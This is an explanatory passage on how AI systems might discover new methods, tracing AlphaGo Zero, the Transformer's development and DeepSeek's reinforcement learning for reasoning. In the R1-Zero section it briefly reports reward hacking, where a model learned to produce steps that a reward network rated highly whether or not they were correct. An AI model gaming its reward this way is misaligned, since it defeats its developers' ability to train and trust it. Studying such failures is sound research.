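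Silver and Hassabis report that, over millions of games, this cycle led AlphaGo Zero to unconventional strategies and new moves. The three steps of discovering a single move are easy to identify. Every legal move is a candidate, the search selects one, and the results of games roughly establish whether it was good.

Calling this "experience" may be slightly misleading. The rules of Go already determine which moves are best, so AlphaGo Zero, like AlphaProof, worked out the consequences of what it was given and received no new facts about the world. It differed from a language model with the rules in its context window mainly in that it searched and kept updating its weights. The result fits Byrnes's emphasis on lasting changes to the learner but is little evidence that discovery requires contact with the world.

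People also had to find the method, and they did not get there directly. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, traces self-play back to Arthur Samuel's checkers program and Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, which were described in print decades before anyone made the idea work this well in Go. Even then, DeepMind built the more complicated AlphaGo first and only afterwards the simpler AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. AlphaGo Zero discovered only moves and strategies. It could not change its own learning method, and a new paradigm would have to come from such a change.

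### Models that outplay the people they imitate

A model can also surpass the players in its dataset without self-play. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained Transformers to predict the next character in written records of chess games from the website Lichess. The models had no access to the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers trained three models, one each on games by players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500, and rated each model from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. The first two reached ratings of around 1,500, which put the first more than 400 points above any player in its training data.

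They did so only when the researchers lowered the temperature, a setting τ that controls how strongly a program favours the likeliest option. If the model gives option i the probability qᵢ, the program picks it with probability

qᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ qⱼ^(1/τ)

At τ = 1, these are the model's own probabilities. As τ approaches 0, the program always picks the most likely option. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting in which every player is equally likely to have made any given move, that a perfect imitator at τ = 1 cannot do better on average than the best player it imitates. But at a low temperature, it in effect plays the move that wins a vote among the players.

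Five hypothetical players face the same position. Each finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise plays a wrong move that none of the others plays. In their pooled games, the best move has a share of 40% and each of the five wrong moves has 12%. A model that has learned these shares plays the best move 40% of the time at a sampling temperature of τ = 1, 69% at τ = 0.5 and 96% at τ = 0.25.

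The vote stops working if too many players make the same mistake:

| Players who share one mistake | Share of the best move | Share of the commonest mistake | Move at a temperature near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 12% | Best move |
| Three of five | 40% | 36% | Best move |
| Four of five | 40% | 48% | Mistake |
| All five | 40% | 60% | Mistake |

In the last two rows, the five players are right 40% of the time, but lowering the temperature makes the model almost never right.

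The chess results fit this account. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and different players blunder in different ways. The third model, however, did not surpass the 1,500-rated players it had learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 is roughly a 1,500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same relationship does not hold between players rated 1,500 and 2,000. In common positions, the moves in the third dataset were indeed less varied. The first two models also both ended up near 1,500, which suggests that voting may bring a model to about the level these players would reach without their blunders, and no further. Zhang and colleagues say their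 findings are not evidence that a model can come up with solutions beyond those of human experts.

A later paper by an overlapping group, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), shows that a model can sometimes overcome shared errors as well. The researchers invented many facts about fictional people and places and trained language models on text by simulated experts who each knew some of those facts. With 100 experts who each got only 20% of the facts right and made unrelated errors, a model answered over 80% of questions correctly. The researchers also studied experts who knew only certain subjects. A majority vote can fail if everyone outside a subject shares the same misconception about it, but a model can still do well if the experts write mostly about what they know. With enough such experts, accuracy was nearly perfect even when each knew only 1% of the facts.

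Abreu and colleagues also tested a model on questions that no single expert could answer. For example, a question might ask which city a person works in, when one expert knows the person's employer and another knows which city that employer is in. The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a method that used only simple associations between words. When the model wrote out the intermediate fact, it answered over 60% correctly. This is a small case of what Boden calls combination, and makes it more plausible that a model could join ideas from papers whose authors never read each other's work. But those ideas have to be in the corpus, and the researchers note that their framework does not cover discovering skills that none of the sources has.

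A field that is about to change its paradigm is probably closer to the bottom of the table. If nearly everyone accepts a wrong assumption, no group of experts is writing from better knowledge, and a low temperature will make a model more conventional than the average researcher. A higher temperature would produce more unusual ideas, but the model would need another way to select the ones worth pursuing.

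### What a game supplies and research lacks

In Go, the game itself gives the program another way to tell good moves from bad. The rules also determine every legal move, at most 361 points on the board and a pass, so the program doesn't have to invent candidates, whereas no such list exists for learning methods. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, planned its moves without access to the rules by learning to predict how a game would develop, but it still practised in real games with a fixed set of moves and clear results.

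The program can also determine the winner of a finished game immediately and with certainty. A new network design is harder to judge, because it can outperform existing designs at a small size and do worse at a large one, or do worse only because its inventors chose poor training settings. Self-play also always provides an opponent of about equal strength. Even a program that plays at random wins about half its games against itself, so it has successes to learn from at the start. A beginner's proposals for new learning methods would nearly all fail, and the failures would reveal much less about what to try next.

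Testing a network design also takes far more computation than running one simulation in a Go program. Self-play as a whole takes a lot of computation. *Neural Networks for Chess* estimates that 15 hours of it on DeepMind's computers would take months or even years on a home computer. But a single simulation takes very little, and AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 of them to choose one move. If testing a network design took one processor a day, 1,600 tests would take it more than four years. Researchers can run many processors at once and try designs at a small size first, but they still have to choose what to test far more carefully than a Go program does.

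## The Transformer: what was in print by 2016 and what took experiment

The Google researchers who developed the Transformer had to choose what to test in this way. They could read everything in print about network design and could train networks to compare the results, although a single run of their larger model took three and a half days. How much of the design they could have reached by reading alone depends on its details. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017) describes a network for translating English into German and French.

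### How the Transformer works

To translate "bank" into German, a network has to know whether the sentence is about a river or about money, so it needs some way to combine information from different words. The leading systems before 2017 were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a fixed-size list of numbers, the hidden state, after each word:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ stands for the word at position t. The network cannot compute the fiftieth state before the forty-ninth, so it makes poor use of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. Information about the first word also has to survive 49 updates to reach the fiftieth state.

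The Transformer has no hidden state of this kind. It represents each token as a list of numbers, or vector, and multiplies that vector by three matrices of learned weights to get a query, a key and a value. For each token, the network compares the query with the keys of all the tokens and uses the results as weights in an average of their values. For a whole sentence at once, the formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

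Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, with one token per row, and dₖ is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose the text is "river bank flooded" and the query for "bank" is (1, 2, 0, 1). All the numbers in this example are invented. The first entry of each value stands for water and the second for money, although entries in a real network rarely have such clear meanings.

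| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (1, 2, 1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 67% | (1, 0) |
| bank | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 9% | (0.5, 0.5) |
| flooded | (2, 0, 3, 2) | 4 | 2 | 24% | (0.8, 0) |

The score for "river" is the dot product 1×1 + 2×2 + 0×1 + 1×1 = 6. The weighted average of the three values is about (0.91, 0.05), which moves "bank" from halfway between its two meanings to close to the one about water. The network can compute the new vectors for all three words at the same time, because none depends on another. In the half of the network that writes the translation, a token may use only itself and earlier tokens, so the program sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity. Without "flooded", the weights would be 88% for "river" and 12% for "bank".

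Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from growing too large as dₖ increases. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ. Without the division, scores of 8 or −8 would be common with 64 entries. Softmax gives a score of 8 almost 3,000 times the weight of a score of 0, so it would often put nearly all the weight on one token, leaving very small gradients for training.

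A single average can blur together information the network needs to keep separate. The Transformer therefore runs eight attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices and uses vectors of 64 entries instead of 512, so all eight together take about as much computation as one full-sized head. A small feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately.

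Attention alone does not account for word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would produce the same three vectors. The Transformer therefore adds a position signal, built from sine and cosine waves of different lengths, to each token's vector at the start. Two further parts make a deep network easier to train. A residual connection adds the input of each step back to its output, giving x + f(x), so the step has to learn only a correction. Layer normalisation then rescales the vector, which stops its entries from growing or shrinking too much across many layers. The 2017 network has six layers for reading the sentence and six for writing the translation.

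### The parts and where they came from

Most of these parts were already in print, as the references in the 2017 paper make clear.

| Part | Earlier publication | Where researchers had used it |
|---|---|---|
| One network to read a sentence and another to write its translation | Sutskever and colleagues, 2014; Cho and colleagues, 2014 | Recurrent translation |
| Attention | Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014 | Translation, on top of a recurrent network |
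| Self-attention, between the words of one text | Cheng, Dong and Lapata, 2016; Parikh and colleagues, 2016; Lin and colleagues, 2017 | Reading comprehension, comparing sentences, representing sentences |
| Translation without recurrence | Kalchbrenner and colleagues, 2016; Gehring and colleagues, 2017 | Convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring words |
| Residual connections | He and colleagues, 2016 | Image recognition |
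| Layer normalisation | Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016 | Mainly recurrent networks |
| Position signals | Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2015; Gehring and colleagues, 2017 | Question answering, convolutional translation |
| Division by √dₖ | None cited | |
| Several attention heads | None cited | |

The closest precursor is probably a 2016 paper in which Parikh and colleagues used attention without any recurrent network to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Jakob Uszkoreit, a co-author, later proposed taking the same approach to translation.

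Some of the mathematics is much older. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2023), in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, points out that attention is a form of kernel smoothing, which E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson introduced independently in 1964. To estimate an unknown value at a new point x, their method averages the known values yᵢ and gives more weight to points that resemble x:

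estimate(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) / Σⱼ K(xⱼ, x)

The function K measures similarity. If K is e raised to the power of query · key / √dₖ, this is the calculation for "bank" above. The earliest published statement of the connection that Shalizi has found is by Tsai and colleagues in 2019, five years after attention came into use for translation. This is a fairly good example of a connection that the literature implied but nobody had pointed out, and a model that had read both statistics and machine learning might have noticed it. It is less clear that noticing it would have helped. Shalizi points out that many able people worked on kernel methods for years without achieving anything like the results of today's language models.

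Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-invented a widely used recurrent network called the LSTM, claims priority for a closer relative, the fast-weight networks he published in the early 1990s. Gwern also regards them as an anticipation of the Transformer. In a fast-weight network, one network learns to change the weights of another as it reads. In modern notation, each token adds the product of its value and its key to a table of numbers S, and a later query reads from that table:

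S = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ, and output = Sq = Σᵢ (kᵢ · q) vᵢ

This is attention without the softmax. In the example, the network would multiply the three values by their raw scores of 6, 2 and 4. Schmidhuber's claim is reasonable as far as the formula goes, but an important practical difference is that the table S stays the same size however long the text is, whereas a Transformer keeps the key and value of every token.

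*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) compared Transformers with several large modern networks that, like Schmidhuber's, compress what they have read into a table of fixed size. Nearly all of the fixed-size networks matched or beat ordinary Transformers on standard benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge and common sense. But when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated a fact from a question about it, they recalled the fact only 72% to 98% of the time, compared with at least 99.5% for the Transformers. Someone who rediscovered Schmidhuber's work in 2016 could have derived the formula for attention from it, but would have had trouble working out how much the difference between the two mattered.

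### The result that was missing

No text in 2016 reported that a translation network would do better with attention and no recurrence. The published scores even slightly favored recurrent networks. Researchers compare translation systems by BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's translations overlap with human ones on a scale from 0 to 100. ByteNet, the best-known convolutional system of 2016, scored below Google's recurrent system on English to German. The next table gives the single-model scores that Vaswani and colleagues collected, along with their estimates of the computation used in training.

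| System | Main mechanism | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | Training cost for English–German (10¹⁸ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteNet, 2016 | Convolution | 23.75 | – | – |
| Google's system, 2016 | Recurrence | 24.6 | 39.92 | 23 |
| Mixture of experts, 2017 | Recurrence | 26.03 | 40.56 | 20 |
| ConvS2S, 2017 | Convolution | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 |
| Transformer, base | Attention | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 |
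| Transformer, big | Attention | 28.4 | 41.8 | 23 |

On English to German, the base model beat every earlier system, including combinations of several models, at about a third of the cost of the cheapest one listed. It trained in 12 hours on eight processors. On English to French, it did worse than all of the earlier systems, although it also used far less computation. A team that had tested only the base model, and only on French, might well have given up. The big model did better than any earlier single model on both language pairs. (Its French score is 41.8 in the abstract and the table but 41.0 in the text, which would put it slightly below the best combination of earlier models.)

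Vaswani and colleagues also ran ablations, changing parts of the base model and measuring the effect on a separate set of English–German sentences. The unchanged model scored 25.8. With one attention head it scored 24.9, with 16 heads 25.8, and with 32 heads 25.4. Reducing the six layers in each half to two lowered the score to 23.7. Without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training, the score was 24.6. Learned position signals worked about as well as the sine waves, scoring 25.7. Shorter keys also reduced quality, which led the researchers to suspect that a more complicated comparison than the dot product might work better. In 2016, researchers could have inferred from theory that several heads would be useful, but they could hardly have predicted how many.

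None of these ablations restored recurrence or removed the residual connections or the normalisation, so the evidence for the central idea came from comparing complete systems, which also differed in how they were trained. In 2018 Chen and colleagues, also at Google, combined a recurrent translation network with several of the newer techniques, and the resulting model outscored the Transformer on both language pairs. Removing recurrence may therefore have improved translation quality less than the 2017 scores suggest. Its more important effect turned out to be making training much easier to spread over many processors.

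### How the team found the design

A footnote in "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) lists what each of its eight authors contributed. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models. Noam Shazeer proposed scaled dot-product attention, multiple attention heads and the sine-wave position signals, and Niki Parmar tested "countless model variants".

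Uszkoreit has said that he began working on self-attention around 2014. His 2016 paper reported encouraging results on short pieces of text, but his co-authors preferred to use the method in Google's products. Many people, including his father, a well-known computational linguist, doubted that anything so simple could replace recurrence. This resembles Felin and Holweg's account of a belief that goes beyond the available evidence, though by then Uszkoreit had some evidence and a good argument about hardware.

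The first Transformers were only about as good as the recurrent alternatives. They improved considerably after Shazeer overheard a conversation about the project, joined the team and wrote his own version of the code. Uszkoreit thinks mechanisms like self-attention need very careful implementation before they show any sign of working. Aidan Gomez, an intern on the team, recalls the last weeks as fast trial and error, with the team removing and replacing parts to see which ones helped.

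Some of these trials surprised the people running them. According to NVIDIA's write-up of a panel it hosted in 2024, Llion Jones recalled that the team had begun "throwing bits of the model away" to see how much worse it would get, and that it started getting better. The team had read the literature and worked on the design for months, yet they predicted the wrong direction for some of their own ablations. There is little reason to expect that a language model that had read the same literature but run no experiments would predict them reliably.

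Other choices depended less on experiment. Buteau, in *Lessons from Llion Jones*, quotes Jones as saying that the team designed the Transformer to run as fast as possible on the hardware of the time. In the Weights & Biases interview *Aidan Gomez Scaling LLMs and Accelerating Adoption*, Gomez likewise says the aim was a simpler architecture that would scale better than recurrent networks. According to Stellar Moments' panel summary *Closing the Intelligence Gap* (2026), Jones now considers the Transformer a breakthrough in engineering more than in architecture.

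### The logical route and the real one

Later descriptions can make the Transformer look like the obvious next step. *adaptNMT* (2024), a paper about translation software, calls it "a natural line of investigation" to see whether attention alone could do most of the translation. Gwern goes much further and sketches an imaginary history in which each new design solves a problem with the previous one.

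That history starts with a program that counts which words follow which. It fails on rare combinations, so the next program gives each word a vector and can apply what it learns about "queen" to "king". This program takes in only a few words at a time, and enlarging the window requires too many weights. Its successor, a convolutional network, slides one set of weights along the text instead. Distant words still affect each other only through many layers, so another design mixes all positions at once, using weights that stay fixed after training. A further design lets the weights depend on the words. It becomes self-attention when every token computes a weight for every other token according to how well the two match. Position signals and multiple heads complete the design.

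Gwern offers this as a way to teach the subject, and says the real discovery took so much trial and error that retracing it would not be enlightening. The imaginary route is also a poor guide to what someone could have done in 2016, because some of its steps did not exist yet. MLP-Mixer, the network that mixes all positions with fixed weights, dates from 2021, and dynamic convolutions, the last step before attention, date from 2019. Gwern considers the step from dynamic convolutions to queries, keys and values the trickiest. A reader in 2016 could have skipped it, though, because Bahdanau and colleagues had published attention for translation in 2014. Gwern also treats the choice of normalisation as an empirical matter, which one could leave to an automated search for better variants.

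Attention's competitors are also easy to overlook in hindsight. In 2016 and early 2017, some researchers were reducing the computation that recurrent networks needed by splitting up their weight matrices. Others were making the networks larger but using only part of them for each word, replacing them with convolutions, or giving them a separate memory. Published results supported all of these approaches. If attention had failed, one of the others could have looked just as natural in a later textbook.

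### Recognition beyond translation

In June 2017 there was little evidence that the Transformer would be useful for much besides translation. Vaswani and colleagues had tried it on one other task, working out the grammatical structure of sentences. With extra training data, the Transformer scored 92.7 out of 100, better than most earlier systems but below the best system's 93.3. They planned to extend it to images, audio and video. Their managers saw the work as one interesting project among many, and the conference accepted it for an evening poster session.

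The Transformer became a paradigm when people trained much larger versions for other purposes. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) includes the main steps in a short history of the field. Google trained BERT, a Transformer, on general text before adapting it to individual tasks. In 2020, OpenAI trained one design at a range of sizes, up to GPT-3, and tested how well each model could do new tasks from examples in its context window. Gwern doubts that experience with small Transformers would make this ability seem obvious. The ability is a large part of why the Transformer matters now, but neither a reader in 2016 nor the inventors could have chosen the design for that reason.

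Developers of language models now mostly modify existing Transformers. Türkoğlu found that 39 of the 48 language-model architectures added to a widely used software library in 2025 took at least two of their three main building blocks from another model's code. This partly reflects how the library's programmers prefer to write code. Habit may also help explain the Transformer's position. According to VentureBeat's *Attention is all you need creators look beyond Transformers at Nvidia GTC*, Jones told the 2024 panel that a successor would have to be "clearly, obviously better" before people switched. Gomez added that people also have to get excited about it.

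### Why published results are a weak guide to the next design

More recent work suggests that choosing between architectures is difficult even for people who can run experiments. Allen-Zhu tested Canon layers, a small addition to the Transformer that he had helped to develop. A Canon layer adds to each token's vector a weighted sum of that vector and the three before it:

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃

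The network learns a separate set of weights w for each entry, which adds less than 0.2% to its total number of weights. In earlier tests, on networks with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens of text, the benefit was generally smaller than the differences between runs that varied only in their random seed. Tests of this size are typical of academic research, and a team that stopped there could easily have dropped the idea.

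Allen-Zhu then trained 64 models from scratch, with up to 8 billion weights, on one or two trillion tokens each. In sixteen of these runs, he compared ordinary Transformers with versions that had Canon layers and applied the position signal to only a quarter of the entries in each head. In all four combinations of model size and training length, the worst run with Canon layers had a higher average benchmark score than the best run without them. With Canon layers, the largest model reached the same score on a standard knowledge test with about 30% less text. Each run of that size cost roughly $100,000. The newer runs also used better text, so Allen-Zhu cannot tell whether the quality or the quantity of the data made the difference visible. He had an interest in the outcome, though he published the code and results of all 64 runs.

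In the same research, the main differences had already appeared in networks with fewer than 100 million weights, trained on artificial tasks at between a hundredth and a thousandth of the cost per run. A small experiment can therefore be enough for researchers who cannot afford large runs, if they know what to measure. But the small networks still had to be trained, and nobody could be sure that their results would carry over to large networks until Allen-Zhu had trained those too.

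A system that learns only from text depends on what experimenters write down, and they often leave out what it would need. Türkoğlu examined 40 technical reports on openly available language models and identified 73 claims that some part of the architecture or training was new:

| Evidence for the claimed improvement | Number of claims |
|---|---|
| A comparison that changed only the new part | 19 |
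| A comparison that changed other things too | 20 |
| No comparison | 34 |

Only four of the 40 reports mentioned more than one training run. Türkoğlu used language models to classify the claims, and no person has checked the classifications, so the exact figures are uncertain. The reports also date from 2020 onwards, when such tests were far more expensive than in 2016. But the problem had partly existed earlier. By the same standard, the 2017 paper supported its central claim only with a comparison that changed other things too, although Türkoğlu counts the Transformer among the advances whose inventors did test their method.

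Türkoğlu also cites a 2021 study in which Narang and colleagues tested many proposed changes to the Transformer in one shared program and found that most did not help. A faithful model of published papers would have predicted that nearly every change would succeed, and would usually have been wrong.

### What a reader in 2016 could have done

A well-read person at the end of 2016 could have proposed the basic idea of the Transformer, and Uszkoreit did. Attention without recurrence had worked on one language task, and other researchers had removed recurrence from translation. Putting the two together is a combination in Boden's sense, and a language model trained on text up to that year could plausibly have included it in a long list of suggestions. It would have been less likely to produce a complete specification, because the scaling and the multiple heads were new and the design depended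 on many settings, such as a learning rate that rises for the first 4,000 steps and then falls. The right idea, tested with some bad settings, could have looked like a failure.

Researchers could partly narrow the choice of architecture on paper. For a sentence of n tokens with vectors of d entries, the work grows with n²d in a self-attention layer and with nd² in a recurrent layer. With 50 tokens and 512 entries, that is about 1.3 million against 13 million, ignoring constant factors. An attention layer can also process all positions at once, and it connects any two words directly. These were good reasons to put attention on a shortlist. But convolutional networks could also process all positions at once, and recurrent networks still had better published translation scores. Averaging over many words also loses detail, which was a theoretical concern. Vaswani and colleagues used multiple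 heads to counteract this, but nobody could have known from the literature whether that would be enough.

Only training could establish that the design worked. The decisive experiments used little compute by today's standards, with the base model training for 12 hours on eight processors, but they came after months of work on versions that did no better than the recurrent networks they were meant to replace.

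## Reinforcement learning for reasoning: old parts and a late success

The Transformer's inventors spent months experimenting after they had the main idea, but RL for reasoning took years. Its central formula dates from 1992, and by 2022 researchers had published a simple version of the whole training loop. The first leading language model trained this way, OpenAI's o1, did not appear until September 2024. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives verifiable rewards as one reason the method then became central.

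### How the method works

The training program gives the model a problem with a known answer, such as how many positive whole numbers divide 72. The model writes several solutions, which differ because the program draws tokens at random. A checking program compares only the final answers with the correct one, 12, and gives each solution a reward of 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. Training then changes the weights to make the successful solutions more likely and the others less likely.

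DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, sets the size of each change with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It compares the reward rᵢ of each solution with the rewards of the other solutions to the same problem:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Aᵢ is the solution's advantage. If the model writes four solutions and one is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43.

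| How the solution counts the divisors of 72 | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists them and misses two | 10 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Writes 72 as 2³ × 3² and multiplies (3 + 1) × (2 + 1) | 12 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Writes 72 as 2³ × 3² and multiplies 3 × 2 | 6 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Writes 72 as 2³ × 3² and adds 4 + 3 | 7 | 0 | −0.58 |

The update makes every token of the correct solution more likely and every token of the other three less likely. This is crude because two of the failed solutions begin with the right factorisation, and the update makes that step less likely along with the mistake after it. Over many samples, however, good steps appear more often in solutions that succeed, which averages out much of this error.

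Rare successes have a larger effect than common ones. If three of the four solutions were correct, each correct one would have an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. If all four were correct, or all four wrong, every solution would match the average and the model would learn nothing from the problem. GRPO also limits how far a single update can shift a token's probability, and adds a small penalty for moving away from an earlier copy of the model.

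### The parts in print

The core of this calculation is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. When a network takes an action a and earns a reward r, REINFORCE changes the weights in proportion to

(r − b) ∇ ln π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability the network assigned to the action, and ∇ ln π(a) is the direction in weight space that increases the logarithm of that probability fastest. The baseline b is the expected reward, for which GRPO uses the group's average reward.

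If b is zero and every reward is 1 or 0, the failed attempts drop out of the formula, leaving ordinary next-token training on the successful ones. Zelikman and colleagues did essentially this in 2022 with a method called STaR. They had a language model write out its reasoning, trained it on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeated the cycle. By then, other researchers had shown that language models solve more problems when they write intermediate steps, and OpenAI was using RL to train models on people's preferences.

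In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a separate network, called a verifier, to estimate whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was correct, and used it to choose among many attempts. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained verifiers on people's judgements of each step of a solution. These verifiers picked correct solutions more reliably than those trained only on final answers.

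By the end of 2023, researchers therefore had an RL algorithm, models that could write out their reasoning, problems with checkable answers and a published example of training on checked solutions. No one had published a demonstration that thousands of rounds of this training would make a very large model good at competition mathematics. OpenAI supplied part of the missing evidence when it released o1, though it kept the training details secret. When DeepSeek explained its own method in January 2025, competitors already knew that some form of RL on long reasoning worked.

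### What DeepSeek did with R1-Zero

The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes two models: R1, the product, and R1-Zero, which was closer to an experiment. Developers usually begin post-training with example solutions, often written by people. The team skipped this stage for R1-Zero because they suspected that human solutions omit checking and second thoughts that could help a model, and that imitating them would limit the approaches it tried.

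They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights and had been pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They prompted the model to reason before answering, without specifying how to reason. The reward gave equal weight to a correct result and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. Each update used 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, so the model had written about 5.3 million solutions after 10,400 updates.

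The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number.

| Model | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training | 9.3% |
| R1-Zero at the start of RL | 15.6% |
| R1-Zero after RL | 77.9% |
| R1-Zero after RL, taking the commonest of 16 answers | 86.7% |
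| o1 | 79.2% |
| R1 | 79.8% |

During training, R1-Zero's solutions grew longer, and it began to recheck its work and try alternatives. At one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. Training did not directly reward any of these habits, so they must have spread because they led to correct answers more often. The model also mixed English and Chinese within a single solution. When the team later added a reward for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly.

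R1-Zero is nevertheless an imperfect test of what RL can do with a model trained on human writing. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some web pages in the pretraining data contained answers by OpenAI's models, and that the base model had seen a great deal of written reasoning. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematical model released in August 2024, a month before o1. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on the 2025 examination, which did not exist when the model was released. The version its developers had trained to follow instructions scored 7.9% and 4.6%. This is good evidence that the method does not need examples from an earlier reasoning model. The comparison doesn't measure exactly how much RL contributed, because it is with a differently trained version rather than the base model.

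### What a reader in 2023 would have recommended

The literature of 2023 would probably have led a researcher to propose a more elaborate method than R1-Zero's. A solution in R1-Zero's training could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later twice that, but checking the final answer gives only one bit of information about the whole solution. Judging each step gives far more information and locates the mistake. Lightman and colleagues had evidence that this worked better, at least for choosing among finished solutions. The success of tree search in Go also suggested a more elaborate method, and standard practice was to start training from human examples.

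*DeepSeek-R1* lists step-by-step rewards and tree search among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts. Rewarding steps required defining a step, which is hard for reasoning in general, and judging whether each step was correct. Models judged steps unreliably, and people could not judge enough of them. When a trained network supplied the reward, the model learned to produce steps that the network rated highly whether or not they were correct, a problem known as reward hacking. The network was still useful for ranking finished answers, which is roughly what the published evidence had been about.

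To use tree search, the team divided answers into parts and used a second network to estimate which partial answers were promising, much as AlphaGo Zero's network evaluates positions. But a Go player has at most a few hundred moves to choose from, whereas the number of possible continuations of a text grows exponentially with its length. When the team limited how many continuations the search could explore from each point, the model tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The second network was also hard to train, and without good estimates the search could not produce better training data for the next round.

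The team says these failures do not prove the approaches unworkable, and another group might have made them work. Not all published results favoured detailed feedback, either. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that rewarding only final answers produced about as few wrong answers on school mathematics as judging every step, with much less labelling. A language model trained on text up to 2023 could easily have listed the plain method, since STaR was already close to it. But I would be surprised if it had ranked that method above the alternatives, because most published arguments favoured giving the learner more detailed feedback.

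As with the Transformer, bad settings could also have made the right choice look worse than it was. Before GRPO, the usual RL algorithm for language models was PPO, which trains an extra network to predict the final reward from a partial solution. DeepSeek found that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on a set of mathematics problems when one setting was left at the default used in most open-source programs, but nearly as well once the team adjusted it.

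### Why the base model mattered

DeepSeek's first attempts at the plain method also failed. The team began with models of 7 billion and 16 billion weights, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models started repeating themselves and made no use of the extra reasoning. The same method then produced large gains on models of 32, 230 and 671 billion weights.

Part of the explanation may be the arithmetic of GRPO, which learns from correctness only when a group contains both successes and failures. With 16 solutions per problem, the chance of at least one success falls quickly as the base model gets weaker:

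| Chance that a single solution is correct | Chance of at least one success in 16 |
|---|---|
| 15% | 93% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% |

A model in the top row gets useful feedback on nearly every problem. A model in the bottom row would learn something about correct answers from fewer than one problem in 600. Easier problems would help only if what the model learned from them carried over to harder ones.

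Size was not the only factor, because Qwen2-Math-7B improved although it was no bigger than one of the models that had failed. Its specialised training in mathematics presumably made up for its size. Whether rewarding correct final answers taught a language model to reason therefore depended on what the model could already do. Nobody in 2023 could have looked up whether the method would work on DeepSeek-V3-Base, because that model did not exist until December 2024.

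A careful reader could still have reasonably guessed that the plain method would start to work at some model size, because published work showed that larger models were better at mathematics and that a model was more likely to find a correct answer as it made more attempts. But a researcher who tested the method on a small model could have recorded a sound negative result, much as small tests hid the benefit of Canon layers. That result would later have been one more reason for a language model to recommend something else.

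### New abilities or old ones

If the method works only on models that already succeed sometimes, it may not teach them anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. This is ordinary accuracy when k = 1, and at large k it shows which problems a model can solve within a realistic number of tries.

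A made-up example with two problems shows how the two can move in opposite directions:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL-trained models solved more problems at small k, but their base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Making the RL-trained model's output more random did not close the gap.

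A model with many attempts at a mathematics problem might guess the answer, so the researchers read the reasoning on some of the hardest problems the models had solved. Of 25 such school-level problems, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24. Guessing is also unlikely to explain success in programming, where the code has to pass a set of tests. The base model also assigned the RL-trained model's solutions probabilities typical of its own more likely outputs, although this check covered only two problems.

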